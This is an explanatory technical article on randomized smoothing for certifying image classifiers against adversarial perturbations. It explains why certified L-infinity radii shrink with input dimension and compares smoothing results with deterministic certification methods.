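# Impossibility results for randomized smoothing: why certified L-infinity radii shrink as inputs get larger

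## What a smoothing certificate proves, and the question it left open

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, such as a neural network that labels images, into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and returns the most frequent answer. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network mislabel them. Most earlier defences had no proof that they worked, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Smoothing provides a certificate, which is a radius around the input within which no alteration can change the answer.

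The size of that radius depends on how we measure an alteration. For Euclidean length, smoothing gives useful radii even on large photographs. Research on image attacks most often measures the largest change to any single pixel value. For that measure, *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) and *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) both prove that the radius shrinks as images get larger, unless the noise grows too. These theorems limit what anyone can prove from the vote alone, and do not show that smoothed classifiers are easy to fool.

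### A majority vote under noise

The original classifier f, called the base classifier, takes an input of d numbers and returns a class. The dimension d is 3,072 for a 32 by 32 image from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 150,528 for a 224 by 224 image from ImageNet, with three colour values per pixel. At an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often on x plus noise. The noise comes from a smoothing distribution, usually a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. This σ is the noise level, measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

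The top-class probability p1 is the chance that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x, and p2 is the same chance for the runner-up. The score gap delta is p1 minus p2. A certified radius is a distance from x within which g provably returns the same class.

A single grey pixel shows the mechanism. Suppose f returns "dark" for every value below 0.8 and "light" from 0.8 up, except that it also returns "light" between 0.21 and 0.22. At the input 0.2, f returns "dark", but an attacker who brightens the pixel by just over 0.01 gets "light". With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, a noisy copy lands below 0.8 with probability 0.885 and inside the flawed interval with probability 0.008, so p1 is 0.877 and p2 is 0.123. The vote is for "dark", and the flaw hardly affects it. As the pixel gets brighter, the share of "dark" votes falls gradually, reaching one half only after a rise of about 0.595,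 nearly sixty times the change that fools f.

### The Gaussian certificate

In this example one can find the point where the vote changes, because f is fully known and has one input. For a neural network with 150,528 inputs nobody can do that, and a certificate has to rest on something easier to obtain. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first smoothing certificate. They borrowed from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to a computation on a database so that altering one record barely changes the distribution of the results, and they treated the pixels of an image as the records. Their radius was valid but smaller than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact value for Gaussian noise. The prediction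 of g cannot change under any perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), so a normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With only two classes, p2 equals 1 − p1, and the formula reduces to σ × Φ⁻¹(p1). For the grey pixel, this gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.16 = 0.58, slightly less than the 0.595 at which the vote actually changes.

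The formula holds for every base classifier f because it assumes the worst one. For an input x and a perturbation v, the worst f gives class A probability p1 at x and the lowest possible probability at x + v. It does this by assigning to A the points that noise around x reaches often and noise around x + v reaches seldom. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of those two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of v, so the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to v, with A on the near side and another class beyond it. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the most powerful test between two statistical hypotheses.) For A to have probability p1 at x, the boundary must be at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p1) from x. The boundary is closer to x + v by the length of v, so A's probability there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − length/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's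 probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + length/σ). A stays ahead while the first probability exceeds the second, and rearranging that condition gives R.

Nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p1 and p2 whose smoothed prediction changes.

This kind of certificate is called black-box because it uses nothing about f except p1 and p2. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) extend the idea to any noise. They consider all classifiers that give the winning class probability p at x, find the lowest probability any of them gives that class at x + v, and certify x + v if this minimum is above one half. To find the minimum, they sort the points of the input space by the ratio of the noise density centered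 at x to the density centered at x + v. They then assign points to the winning class, highest ratio first, until the assigned points have total probability p under the noise at x.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Earlier certification methods had to follow the computation through the network layer by layer, or solve an optimisation problem over its weights, and none had worked on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' g classified 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certified Euclidean radius of at least 0.5, which is called its certified accuracy at that radius. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%.

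### Lp norms and the corner of the cube

The formula for R measures a perturbation by its Euclidean length, which is its L2 norm. For p of at least 1, the Lp norm of a perturbation v is the p-th root of the sum of |v_i|^p over all coordinates. The L1 norm is therefore the sum of the absolute changes. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of coordinates that change. An Lp ball of radius r around x contains every input whose distance from x in that norm is at most r.

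The L2 and L-infinity balls are fairly similar in two dimensions, where they are a disc and a square, but very different in thousands of dimensions. The perturbation (e, e, ..., e), which changes every coordinate by e, has L-infinity norm e in any dimension, but its L2 norm is e√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Adding it to an input x gives a corner of the cube that forms the L-infinity ball of radius e around x. The centre of each face of the cube is at Euclidean distance e from x, while the corner is 55 times as far away for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times as far for an ImageNet image. The perturbation's Lp norm is e × d^(1/p), so among the norms with p above 2, the mismatch with L2 is greatest for L-infinity.

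Cohen and colleagues illustrate the size of an L2 perturbation using the 255 intensity steps of an ordinary digital image. A perturbation of L2 length 1.0 can change one pixel value by 255 steps, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. A thousand values is less than 1% of an ImageNet image, while an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8 steps can change every value in the image by that much.

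### Total variation distance

Studying non-Gaussian noise requires a general measure of how much the noise around x differs from the noise around x + v. One such measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For example, if the noise on a single coordinate is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, shifting it by 0.05 gives a total variation distance of 0.05. The event "the value lies below −0.45" has probability 0.05 under the original noise and 0 under the shifted noise, and no other event has a larger difference.

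The probability that f returns class A on a noisy copy is the probability that the copy lands in the set of inputs where f returns A. For any set of inputs, some base classifier returns A exactly there. The total variation distance between the noise and its shifted copy is therefore the most that any class's probability can rise or fall, over all possible base classifiers, when the input moves by v. If this distance is less than half the score gap, the winning class does not change. Blum and colleagues base their impossibility proof on this distance.

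The total variation distance caused by the corner perturbation grows with the number of coordinates d, even though the perturbation's L-infinity size stays fixed. If each coordinate gets independent uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and v shifts every coordinate by 0.05, the original and shifted cubes overlap in a fraction 0.95^d of their volume. The total variation distance is therefore 1 − 0.95^d, which is 0.05 for one coordinate, 0.40 for ten and 0.994 for a hundred. For Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, about 0.29, the distances are 0.07, 0.22 and 0.61. The distance grows more slowly for Gaussian noise, but in both cases it grows because the small shifts add up across coordinates, until noise around x and noise around x + v hardly overlap.

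### Three different radii

Papers on smoothing often speak of "the radius" of a classifier at an input, and the word can stand for three quantities.

The true robust radius is the distance from x to the nearest input at which g returns a different class. It depends on every detail of f. In the grey-pixel example it is 0.595.

The black-box radius is the largest radius that one can prove from p1 and p2 alone, so it holds for every base classifier with these two values. In the example it is 0.58. In general it is smaller than the true radius, but the two can be equal. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, its boundary is flat, as in the worst case, and Cohen and colleagues show that their formula gives the exact distance to that boundary.

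Nobody can compute p1 exactly for a neural network, so the reported radius is based on an estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses 100 copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower confidence bound on p1. It takes 1 minus that bound as the value of p2. It abstains if the bound is not above one half, and otherwise returns σ × Φ⁻¹(bound), which is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%. If the grey-pixel classifier returned "dark" for 877 of 1,000 noisy copies, the 99.9% lower bound on p1 would be about 0.84 and the reported radius about 0.50.

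Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If f returned the same class everywhere, the true radius would be infinite, but 100,000 unanimous votes only establish that p1 is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Many users take far fewer samples. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, treat 2,000 runs of the network per input as typical, and as too much computation for many deployments.

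Experiments can help estimate how far a real network's true radius exceeds the reported one. Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier, smoothed with σ = 0.25, by searching for adversarial perturbations just outside the certified region. They found one within 1.5 times the reported radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%. So for about half of the images, the reported radius was within a factor of two of the true one. We can conclude little about the others, because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

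The impossibility theorems concern the black-box radius, which Kumar and colleagues define, for a given noise distribution, as the largest Lp radius that one can certify for all classifiers with given p1 and p2. Blum and colleagues likewise require robustness for every possible base classifier. To prove that such a radius is small, one only needs to construct a classifier with the right p1 and p2 whose vote changes at a nearby point, and that classifier may be nothing like a trained network. The theorems also cap the reported radius, since it cannot exceed the black-box radius except through an unlikely sampling error. They do not limit the true radius of any particular g, or what one could prove by knowing more about f than its vote count. Zargarbashi and colleagues call such a certificate sound but not complete, meaning that it guarantees a stable prediction for any input it covers, though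 inputs it doesn't cover may still be safe.

### The question of 2019

For Gaussian noise, the set of perturbations that one can certify from p1 and p2 is exactly an L2 ball. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give "similarly natural robustness guarantees" for other sets, such as general Lp balls. If so, one could choose the noise to match the attack.

For p below 2, other noise distributions had begun to yield certificates. Lecuyer and colleagues had already certified L1 radii with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and Li and colleagues took that approach further in 2019. For L0, Lee and colleagues used discrete noise that leaves each coordinate unchanged with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with another permitted value chosen at random, and they proved their certificate tight. For p above 2, there was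 only the workaround of certifying an L2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by the square root of d.

The gap concerned L-infinity attacks, which drew the most interest. Blum and colleagues call L-infinity the most standard threat model for adversarial examples, and the usual tests in computer vision let the attacker change every pixel by up to 8 or 16 intensity steps. Lecuyer and colleagues explain that attacks with a large p are generally considered more powerful because they can be harder to see. An L-infinity attack spreads small changes over the whole image, much as a change of lighting would, and can easily remain invisible, whereas people can see an L0 attack, which may change a few pixels by any amount, as a sticker on a road sign does.

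As a warm-up example in 2019, Lee and colleagues worked out the certificate for uniform noise between −γ and γ in each coordinate. The L1 radius is γ × (2p − 1), where p is the top-class probability, and does not depend on the dimension d. The L-infinity radius is 2γ × (1 − (1.5 − p)^(1/d)). With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, both radii are 0.4 for a single coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 image, the L1 radius is still 0.4, but the L-infinity radius is 0.00017, about 4% of one intensity step. Lee and colleagues noted when discussing these radii that uniform noise is a poor choice, and their formula does not show whether a better distribution would avoid the decline.

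## L-infinity radii from Gaussian noise at image scale

Dividing a Gaussian L2 radius by the square root of d gives a valid L-infinity radius for any base classifier. Blum and colleagues credit this step to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman and colleagues, 2019), which raised certified L2 accuracy by training base classifiers on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier. The division replaces the L2 ball with the largest cube that fits inside it, and Gaussian noise allows no larger L-infinity radius for a certificate that uses only p1 and p2.

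### From an L2 radius to an Lp radius

Let R be the L2 radius from Cohen and colleagues' formula. To convert R to an Lp radius, we need the largest L2 norm that a perturbation with a given Lp norm can have.

For p of at least 2, the root mean square of a list of numbers is never larger than the p-th root of the average of their p-th powers. Applied to the d coordinates of a perturbation v, this says

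(‖v‖₂² / d)^(1/2) ≤ (‖v‖ₚᵖ / d)^(1/p),

where ‖v‖₂ is the L2 norm of v and ‖v‖ₚ its Lp norm. Multiplying both sides by √d gives

‖v‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p) × ‖v‖ₚ.

Any perturbation whose Lp norm is below R / d^(1/2 − 1/p) therefore has a Euclidean length below R, and it cannot change the prediction of g. Kumar and colleagues write the resulting certified radius as

r_p = σ / (2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

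At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the formula is the original one. The exponent is 1/6 at p = 3 and 1/4 at p = 4, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows, so the L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √d. On an ImageNet image, an L2 radius of 1 becomes an L3 radius of 0.14, an L4 radius of 0.05 and an L-infinity radius of 0.0026. For p below 2 the radius does not shrink, because a perturbation's L2 norm is never larger than its Lp norm.

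### A brightness classifier attains the bound

The two sides of the inequality are equal when every coordinate changes by the same amount, as at a corner of the cube, so a cube with half-width greater than R/√d would extend outside the L2 ball. Proving that the larger cube cannot be certified also requires a classifier whose vote changes at the corner.

For example, suppose f adds up all the values in an image and returns "night" if the sum is below some threshold and "day" otherwise. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the all-ones direction, in which every value rises equally. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate changes the sum by a normal variable with standard deviation σ√d. For "night" to have probability p1 at x, the threshold must lie σ√d × Φ⁻¹(p1) above the sum at x.

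Now let an attacker brighten every value by e. The sum rises by d × e, and the vote is tied when this equals the distance to the threshold:

e = σ × Φ⁻¹(p1) / √d.

That is exactly R/√d for two classes. The same perturbation has Lp norm e × d^(1/p), or R / d^(1/2 − 1/p), so this one classifier shows that the conversion is tight for every p of at least 2. Kumar and colleagues use a version with two thresholds. The winning class lies below the first and the runner-up above the second, and the vote is tied when the sum has moved to the midpoint between them. They apply this version to many kinds of noise. Putting Gaussian noise into their calculation recovers the formula for r_p, including p2.

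For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5 and p1 = 0.877, the same values as for the single grey pixel, the L2 radius is again 0.58. The grey pixel could change by more than half the range from black to white without changing the vote, but the brightness classifier's vote changes when every value in the image rises by 0.0015, which is 0.38 of one intensity step.

This weakness comes from the day-or-night rule f, whose threshold is so close to the image, and not from smoothing. The boundary of the unsmoothed f passes through the same point. A trained network with p1 = 0.877 may be far more robust in that direction, but its black-box radius is the same.

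### Radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The figures in this part and the next are calculated from the formulas, not from experiments. The value of √d is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, so an L2 radius of 1 gives an L-infinity radius of 0.018 (4.6/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 (0.66/255) on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 radius is exactly seven times as large because ImageNet images are seven times as wide and high. Doubling an image's width and height halves the L-infinity radius that a given L2 radius provides.

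Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. An L2 ball of radius 12.2 contains far more than the L-infinity cube, including every perturbation that turns 148 of the image's values from fully dark to fully bright. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so using it to certify the cube's corners also certifies all those other perturbations.

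The required noise level depends on how decisive the vote is. With two classes and a score gap of 0.5, p1 is 0.75 and R is 0.67σ, so a radius of 8/255 needs σ = 2.6 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 18 on ImageNet. If p1 is 0.99, the required σ falls to 0.75 and 5.2. It falls further as p1 approaches 1, because Φ⁻¹(p1) grows without limit. In principle, any positive σ is enough for any radius if f gives the same answer on nearly all noisy copies. In practice, the number of copies limits how small σ can be for a given radius.

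### The cap set by sampling

The limit of about 3.8σ for 100,000 unanimous votes follows from the Clopper–Pearson confidence bound on p1. When all n noisy copies receive the same label and the permitted failure probability is α, the bound equals α^(1/n), because a classifier with this p1 would produce n unanimous votes with probability α. With α = 0.001, the limit is 3.81σ.

Dividing the required L2 radius by 3.81 gives the smallest noise level at which one can report a given L-infinity radius, even if the classifier predicts the same class for every noisy sample.

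| L-infinity radius | L2 radius, CIFAR-10 | Smallest σ, CIFAR-10 | L2 radius, ImageNet | Smallest σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 | 24.3 | 6.4 |

At σ = 3.2, the standard deviation of the noise is more than three times the range from black to white. Even if a classifier could still recognise anything under such noise, the certificate would reach 8/255 only if the vote were unanimous.

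More samples help very little. Going from 100,000 noisy copies to a million, all with the same label, raises the cap from 3.81σ to 4.35σ and lowers the smallest σ that can certify 8/255 on ImageNet from 3.2 to 2.8. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard smoothing with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes per ImageNet image, so a million would take about twenty. Certifying 8/255 with σ = 1 would require about 3 × 10³⁴ copies, all with the same label. With only 2,000 copies, which Zargarbashi and colleagues treat as typical, the cap is 2.70σ and the smallest σ for that radius on ImageNet is 4.5.

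Estimating p2 separately does not remove the cap either. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that separate bounds on p1 and p2 can certify an input even when p1 is below one half, which the usual procedure cannot. But the permitted failure probability must then be divided among the bounds for all classes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 100,000 unanimous votes, this lowers the cap to about 3.64σ. Delattre and colleagues group the rare classes together, which typically reduces the number of bounds to between three and five and brings the cap back to about 3.77σ. Their method improves certificates for less decisive votes but barely changes the largest possible radius.

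The cap is visible in experiments. In Blum and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy declines steadily as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. They attribute the drop to the cap, as Cohen and colleagues had done for similar curves.

### CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in 2020

Certifying an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of only 0.43. Blum and colleagues, whose paper proves the limits of smoothing for large images, also used smoothing to get the highest certified accuracy in their comparison at this radius. They chose this setting because the dimension of CIFAR-10 is not too high for such a small perturbation, and they wanted to show that even there a certified accuracy of 70% is hard to reach.

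Blum and colleagues followed the set-up of Salman and colleagues with a ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network, but trained it with TRADES. This method uses gradient steps to search for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, and penalises the network for that change as well as for wrong answers on unperturbed images. They limited the perturbation to an L2 distance of 0.435, which is 2/255 times the square root of d, and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 throughout. They then certified an L2 radius for each test image in the usual way and divided it by the square root of d.

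Their table compares the result with the model of Salman and colleagues and with deterministic methods, which prove by calculation, without a random vote, that a network's answer cannot change. The deterministic methods came from groups led by Zhang, Wong, Mirman, Gowal and Xiao between 2018 and 2020.

| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES with smoothing (Blum and colleagues) | 62.6% | 78.8% |
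| Adversarial training with smoothing (Salman and colleagues) | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, deterministic | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, deterministic | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Mirman and colleagues, deterministic | 52.2% | 62.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues, deterministic | 50.0% | 70.2% |
| Xiao and colleagues, deterministic | 45.9% | 61.1% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a method classifies correctly. Smoothing beat the best deterministic method by 8.6 percentage points in certified accuracy and also had higher clean accuracy. The smoothed model trained with TRADES had 1.8 points more certified accuracy than the other smoothed model, but 3.3 points less clean accuracy. The comparison excludes models that used extra unlabelled images, ImageNet pre-training or several networks combined. The figures for all other methods come from their authors'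 published results, so the networks differ from row to row.

The noise level in these experiments, σ = 0.12, is close to the lowest that could certify an L-infinity radius of 2/255. That radius requires an L2 radius of 0.435, or 3.62σ. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest L2 radius that can be certified is 3.81σ, which limits the L-infinity radius to 2.1/255. By calculation, an image is certified at 2/255 only if no more than three of its 100,000 copies receive a different label. More than 60% of the test images passed a test of about this severity, which shows how stable a network can become under small noise.

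### Smoothing results converted from L2

Later work on smoothing has mostly measured progress in L2. The April 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues includes standard smoothing, which uses a base classifier trained on noisy images, and a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues, which averages several such networks to make the vote steadier. Both use σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. The values in the L-infinity column are converted from the L2 results.

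| Test set | L2 radius | L-infinity radius | Standard smoothing | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 41.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 21.8% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.16/255 | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 45.4% | 50.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 34.6% | 39.6% |

In L2, these methods do better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 or 1.0, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Converting the radii to L-infinity reverses the order. The ensemble certifies 48.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of more than two intensity steps, but 39.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of two thirds of a step. An attacker who edits an ordinary image file can change a value only by whole steps of 1/255, so a radius smaller than that rules out no attack on the file.

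According to the table, the ensemble's certified accuracy at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 is between 48.4% and 60.1%, below the 62.6% of 2020. This is largely because its noise level, σ = 0.5, is four times what that radius requires and lowers accuracy on every image. A radius of 8/255, however, requires σ to be at least about 0.5. The table does not go as far as 8/255, but certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so with this noise the ensemble certifies at most 29.5% there.

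Lin and colleagues list two much higher sets of figures that do not belong in this conversion. The first, which includes 78.4% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, is for a method whose noise level varies from pixel to pixel. Gaussian noise of that kind certifies an ellipsoid, and the largest cube inside it depends on the noise levels of all the pixels. The second, which includes 81.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 75.2% at 1.0, is for their own method. It runs the network once, approximates it near the input by a linear function, derives an approximate distribution of class probabilities from that function, and samples the votes from this distribution. The confidence bound therefore applies to the approximation rather than to the network's actual votes.

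When Lin and colleagues counted real votes at σ = 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the smoothed classifier was correct on only 8.4% of the images. Their method, also with a network trained without noise, gave 85.4%. They prove that one step of their approximation is accurate when the network's outputs vary little under the noise, but the proof does not cover the error from replacing the network with a linear function. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to real votes, so it does not guarantee the figures from the approximation.

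### Diffusion models as denoisers

The largest gains in smoothing since 2020 have come from removing the noise before classification. Carlini and colleagues showed how to do this with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise. The denoiser and an ordinary image classifier together form the base classifier f, and the certificate applies unchanged to the combination.

On ImageNet, *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 39.4% at an L2 radius of 2.0, up from 29.5% for the method of Carlini and colleagues. The improvement came from further training about 1% of the classifier's parameters on denoised images. An L2 radius of 2.0 converts to an L-infinity radius of 1.3/255. The method certifies almost the same share of images as the ensemble in the table above, but at twice the radius,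 which now exceeds one intensity step.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million for its ImageNet experiments, but its certified L-infinity radii still stay far below 8/255. The method normally uses a noise level σ of 0.5 or 1.0, chosen separately for each input, and certifies with 10,000 noisy copies, which caps the L2 radius at 3.20σ. Even if every vote agreed at σ = 1.0, an image's L-infinity radius could not exceed 2.1/255. On CIFAR-10, the same noise level and number of copies would allow up to 14.7/255, so a radius of 8/255 is possible there if the classifier is accurate enough under noise.

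Published CIFAR-10 results often end before that point. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which trains the classifier to cope with the errors a denoiser makes when it misjudges the noise, compares methods at L2 radii from 0.25 to 1.0. An L2 radius of 1.0 corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 4.6/255, a little over half of the usual 8/255 budget. Evaluating robustness to L-infinity attacks at the full budget would require results at an L2 radius of 1.74.

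### Deterministic certificates in 2026

The deterministic methods in the 2020 table have successors, so smoothing's lead in that table doesn't establish how the methods rank now. Many of the newer methods build on interval bound propagation. This technique starts with an interval for each pixel value, for example from 2/255 below it to 2/255 above, and calculates layer by layer the range of values that each unit of the network can take. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the intervals can change the network's prediction.

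These intervals describe an L-infinity cube of inputs, so the method doesn't need to convert an L2 radius by dividing it by the square root of d. However, the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. The network therefore has to be trained to keep the ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

Three papers from 2026 show where this research now stands. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* trains a network to imitate another, called the teacher, and tests it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* also uses teachers, which withstand known attacks but have no certificate of their own. It leaves CIFAR-10 at 8/255 out of its comparison of recent progress because Lipschitz networks, another deterministic approach, have been the undisputed leader at that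 radius. The design of these networks limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retrains four interval-based methods at their best published settings in one codebase, to check that its own improvements did not come merely from different code.

The certified accuracies of these methods mean something different from those of smoothing, because a deterministic certificate holds with certainty for a single run of one network, while a smoothing certificate applies to a vote over thousands of runs and has a failure probability, usually 0.1% per image. The smoothing certificate also covers more perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the L2 ball used to certify an L-infinity radius of 2/255 includes a change of 111/255 to a single value, which the deterministic certificate does not cover.

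The two kinds of certificate also fall short of the true robust accuracy for different reasons. A fast verifier may fail to certify a robust image because the ranges it computes are too wide. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* therefore also reports accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on what a slower, exact verifier could prove for the same network. For smoothing, more computation closes only the part of the gap that comes from sampling. The rest remains because the vote count cannot rule out the brightness classifier and others like it.

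Models and data differ just as much. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a seven-layer convolutional network for both teacher and student. The CIFAR-10 experiments of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* use a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Denoised smoothing can also use pretrained models, often trained on more images than the benchmark's training set contains. The 2020 comparison deliberately excluded such extra data. A higher percentage for one method at 2/255 may therefore reflect a larger network or more data rather than a better certificate.

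Image size also limits the deterministic methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* evaluates them on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with an L-infinity radius of 1/255. To certify such a picture, which has 12,288 values, at that radius, smoothing would need an L2 radius of 0.43, the same as for a CIFAR-10 image at 2/255. Denoised smoothing has certified 39.4% of ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels at 1.3/255, a slightly larger radius on images with twelve times as many values.

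## How much noise any distribution needs

Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise takes a noise level of 18 at a score gap of 0.5. Blum and colleagues prove that, for any noise distribution, the minimum noise needed to certify an L-infinity radius grows with the square root of the input dimension d. The Gaussian requirement grows at the same rate, even though Gaussian noise protects a ball much larger than the cube the attacker stays inside.

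### The theorem

Suppose that a smoothing distribution certifies an Lp radius e at score gap delta for every base classifier. This means that whenever the score gap at an input x is above delta, the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at x + v for every perturbation v whose Lp norm is at most e. Let η be the noise, a random list of d numbers. For p of at least 2, its expected squared L2 length satisfies

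E‖η‖₂² ≥ e² × d^(2 − 2/p) × (1 − delta) / (800 × delta²).

Dividing by d gives the average over the coordinates, which is at least e² × d^(1 − 2/p) × (1 − delta) / (800 × delta²). If the noise has mean zero, this is the average variance per coordinate, and its square root corresponds to the noise level σ.

At p = 2, the exponent of d in this average is zero, so the bound does not depend on the dimension. This is consistent with Gaussian noise, for which σ = 2e/delta is enough to certify an L2 radius of e in any dimension. Above p = 2, the minimum σ grows in proportion to d^(1/6) for L3, d^(1/4) for L4 and √d for L-infinity. Converting a Gaussian L2 radius to an Lp radius divides it by the same powers of d.

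### Stable votes require overlapping noise

Blum and colleagues first show that if the certificate holds for every base classifier, the total variation distance between the noise and its copy shifted by v is at most delta, for every v with an Lp norm of at most e. They prove this by constructing a classifier that breaks the certificate whenever the distance exceeds delta.

If the distance is above delta, there is a set S that contains a noisy copy of x with probability a and a noisy copy of x + v with a smaller probability b, where a − b is more than delta. Let f be a randomized classifier with classes 0 and 1. It returns class 1 with probability 1 − b/2 for inputs in S and (1 − b)/2 for all others, so being in S raises the probability by one half. At x, class 1 gets a share of (1 − b)/2 + a/2 of the votes, so the score gap is a − b and the certificate applies. At x + v, class 1 gets (1 −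 b)/2 + b/2, which is one half, so the prediction changes if ties go to class 0. For example, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, class 1 gets 80% of the votes at x and 50% at x + v.

The tie is not essential, because lowering both of f's probabilities very slightly makes class 0 the outright winner at x + v and still leaves the gap at x above delta. Nor does f need to be random. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same input, but if the noise has a density, Lyapunov's theorem on the ranges of measures guarantees that a deterministic f with the same vote shares exists. One can picture it as a very fine pattern of class 0 and class 1 regions in place of the coin flips.

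### No narrow interval can hold much of the noise

Let Z be the noise added to a single number, and let w be the size of the shift. If the total variation distance between Z and Z + w is at most delta, then no interval of width w contains Z with probability above delta.

This follows from comparing how often the two variables reach a threshold t. Z + w is at least t whenever Z is at least t − w. So Z + w reaches t more often than Z does, and the difference is exactly the probability that Z lies between t − w and t. By definition, the total variation distance is at least as large as this difference. (Blum and colleagues take a longer route. They tile the line with copies of the interval, prove that no two tiles differ by more than delta in probability, and note that some tiles must have almost none.)

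Noise that obeys this rule has to spread out. For any distance τ, at most 2τ/w + 1 intervals of width w cover the range from −τ to τ, so Z lies in that range with a probability of at most delta × (2τ/w + 1). Otherwise |Z| is greater than τ. The mean of |Z| is therefore at least τ × (1 − delta − 2 × delta × τ/w), which is largest at τ = w(1 − delta)/(4 × delta). This gives

E|Z| ≥ w × (1 − delta)² / (8 × delta).

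Since the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, E Z² is at least w² × (1 − delta)⁴ / (64 × delta²).

For large delta a different argument works better. Suppose that Z nearly always lies within w/2 of zero. Then Z + w nearly always lies outside that range, so the total variation distance is close to 1. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable with a given mean square can be far from zero, turns this into E Z² ≥ w² × (1 − delta)/8. For every delta, at least one of the two results implies

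E Z² ≥ w² × (1 − delta) / (200 × delta²).

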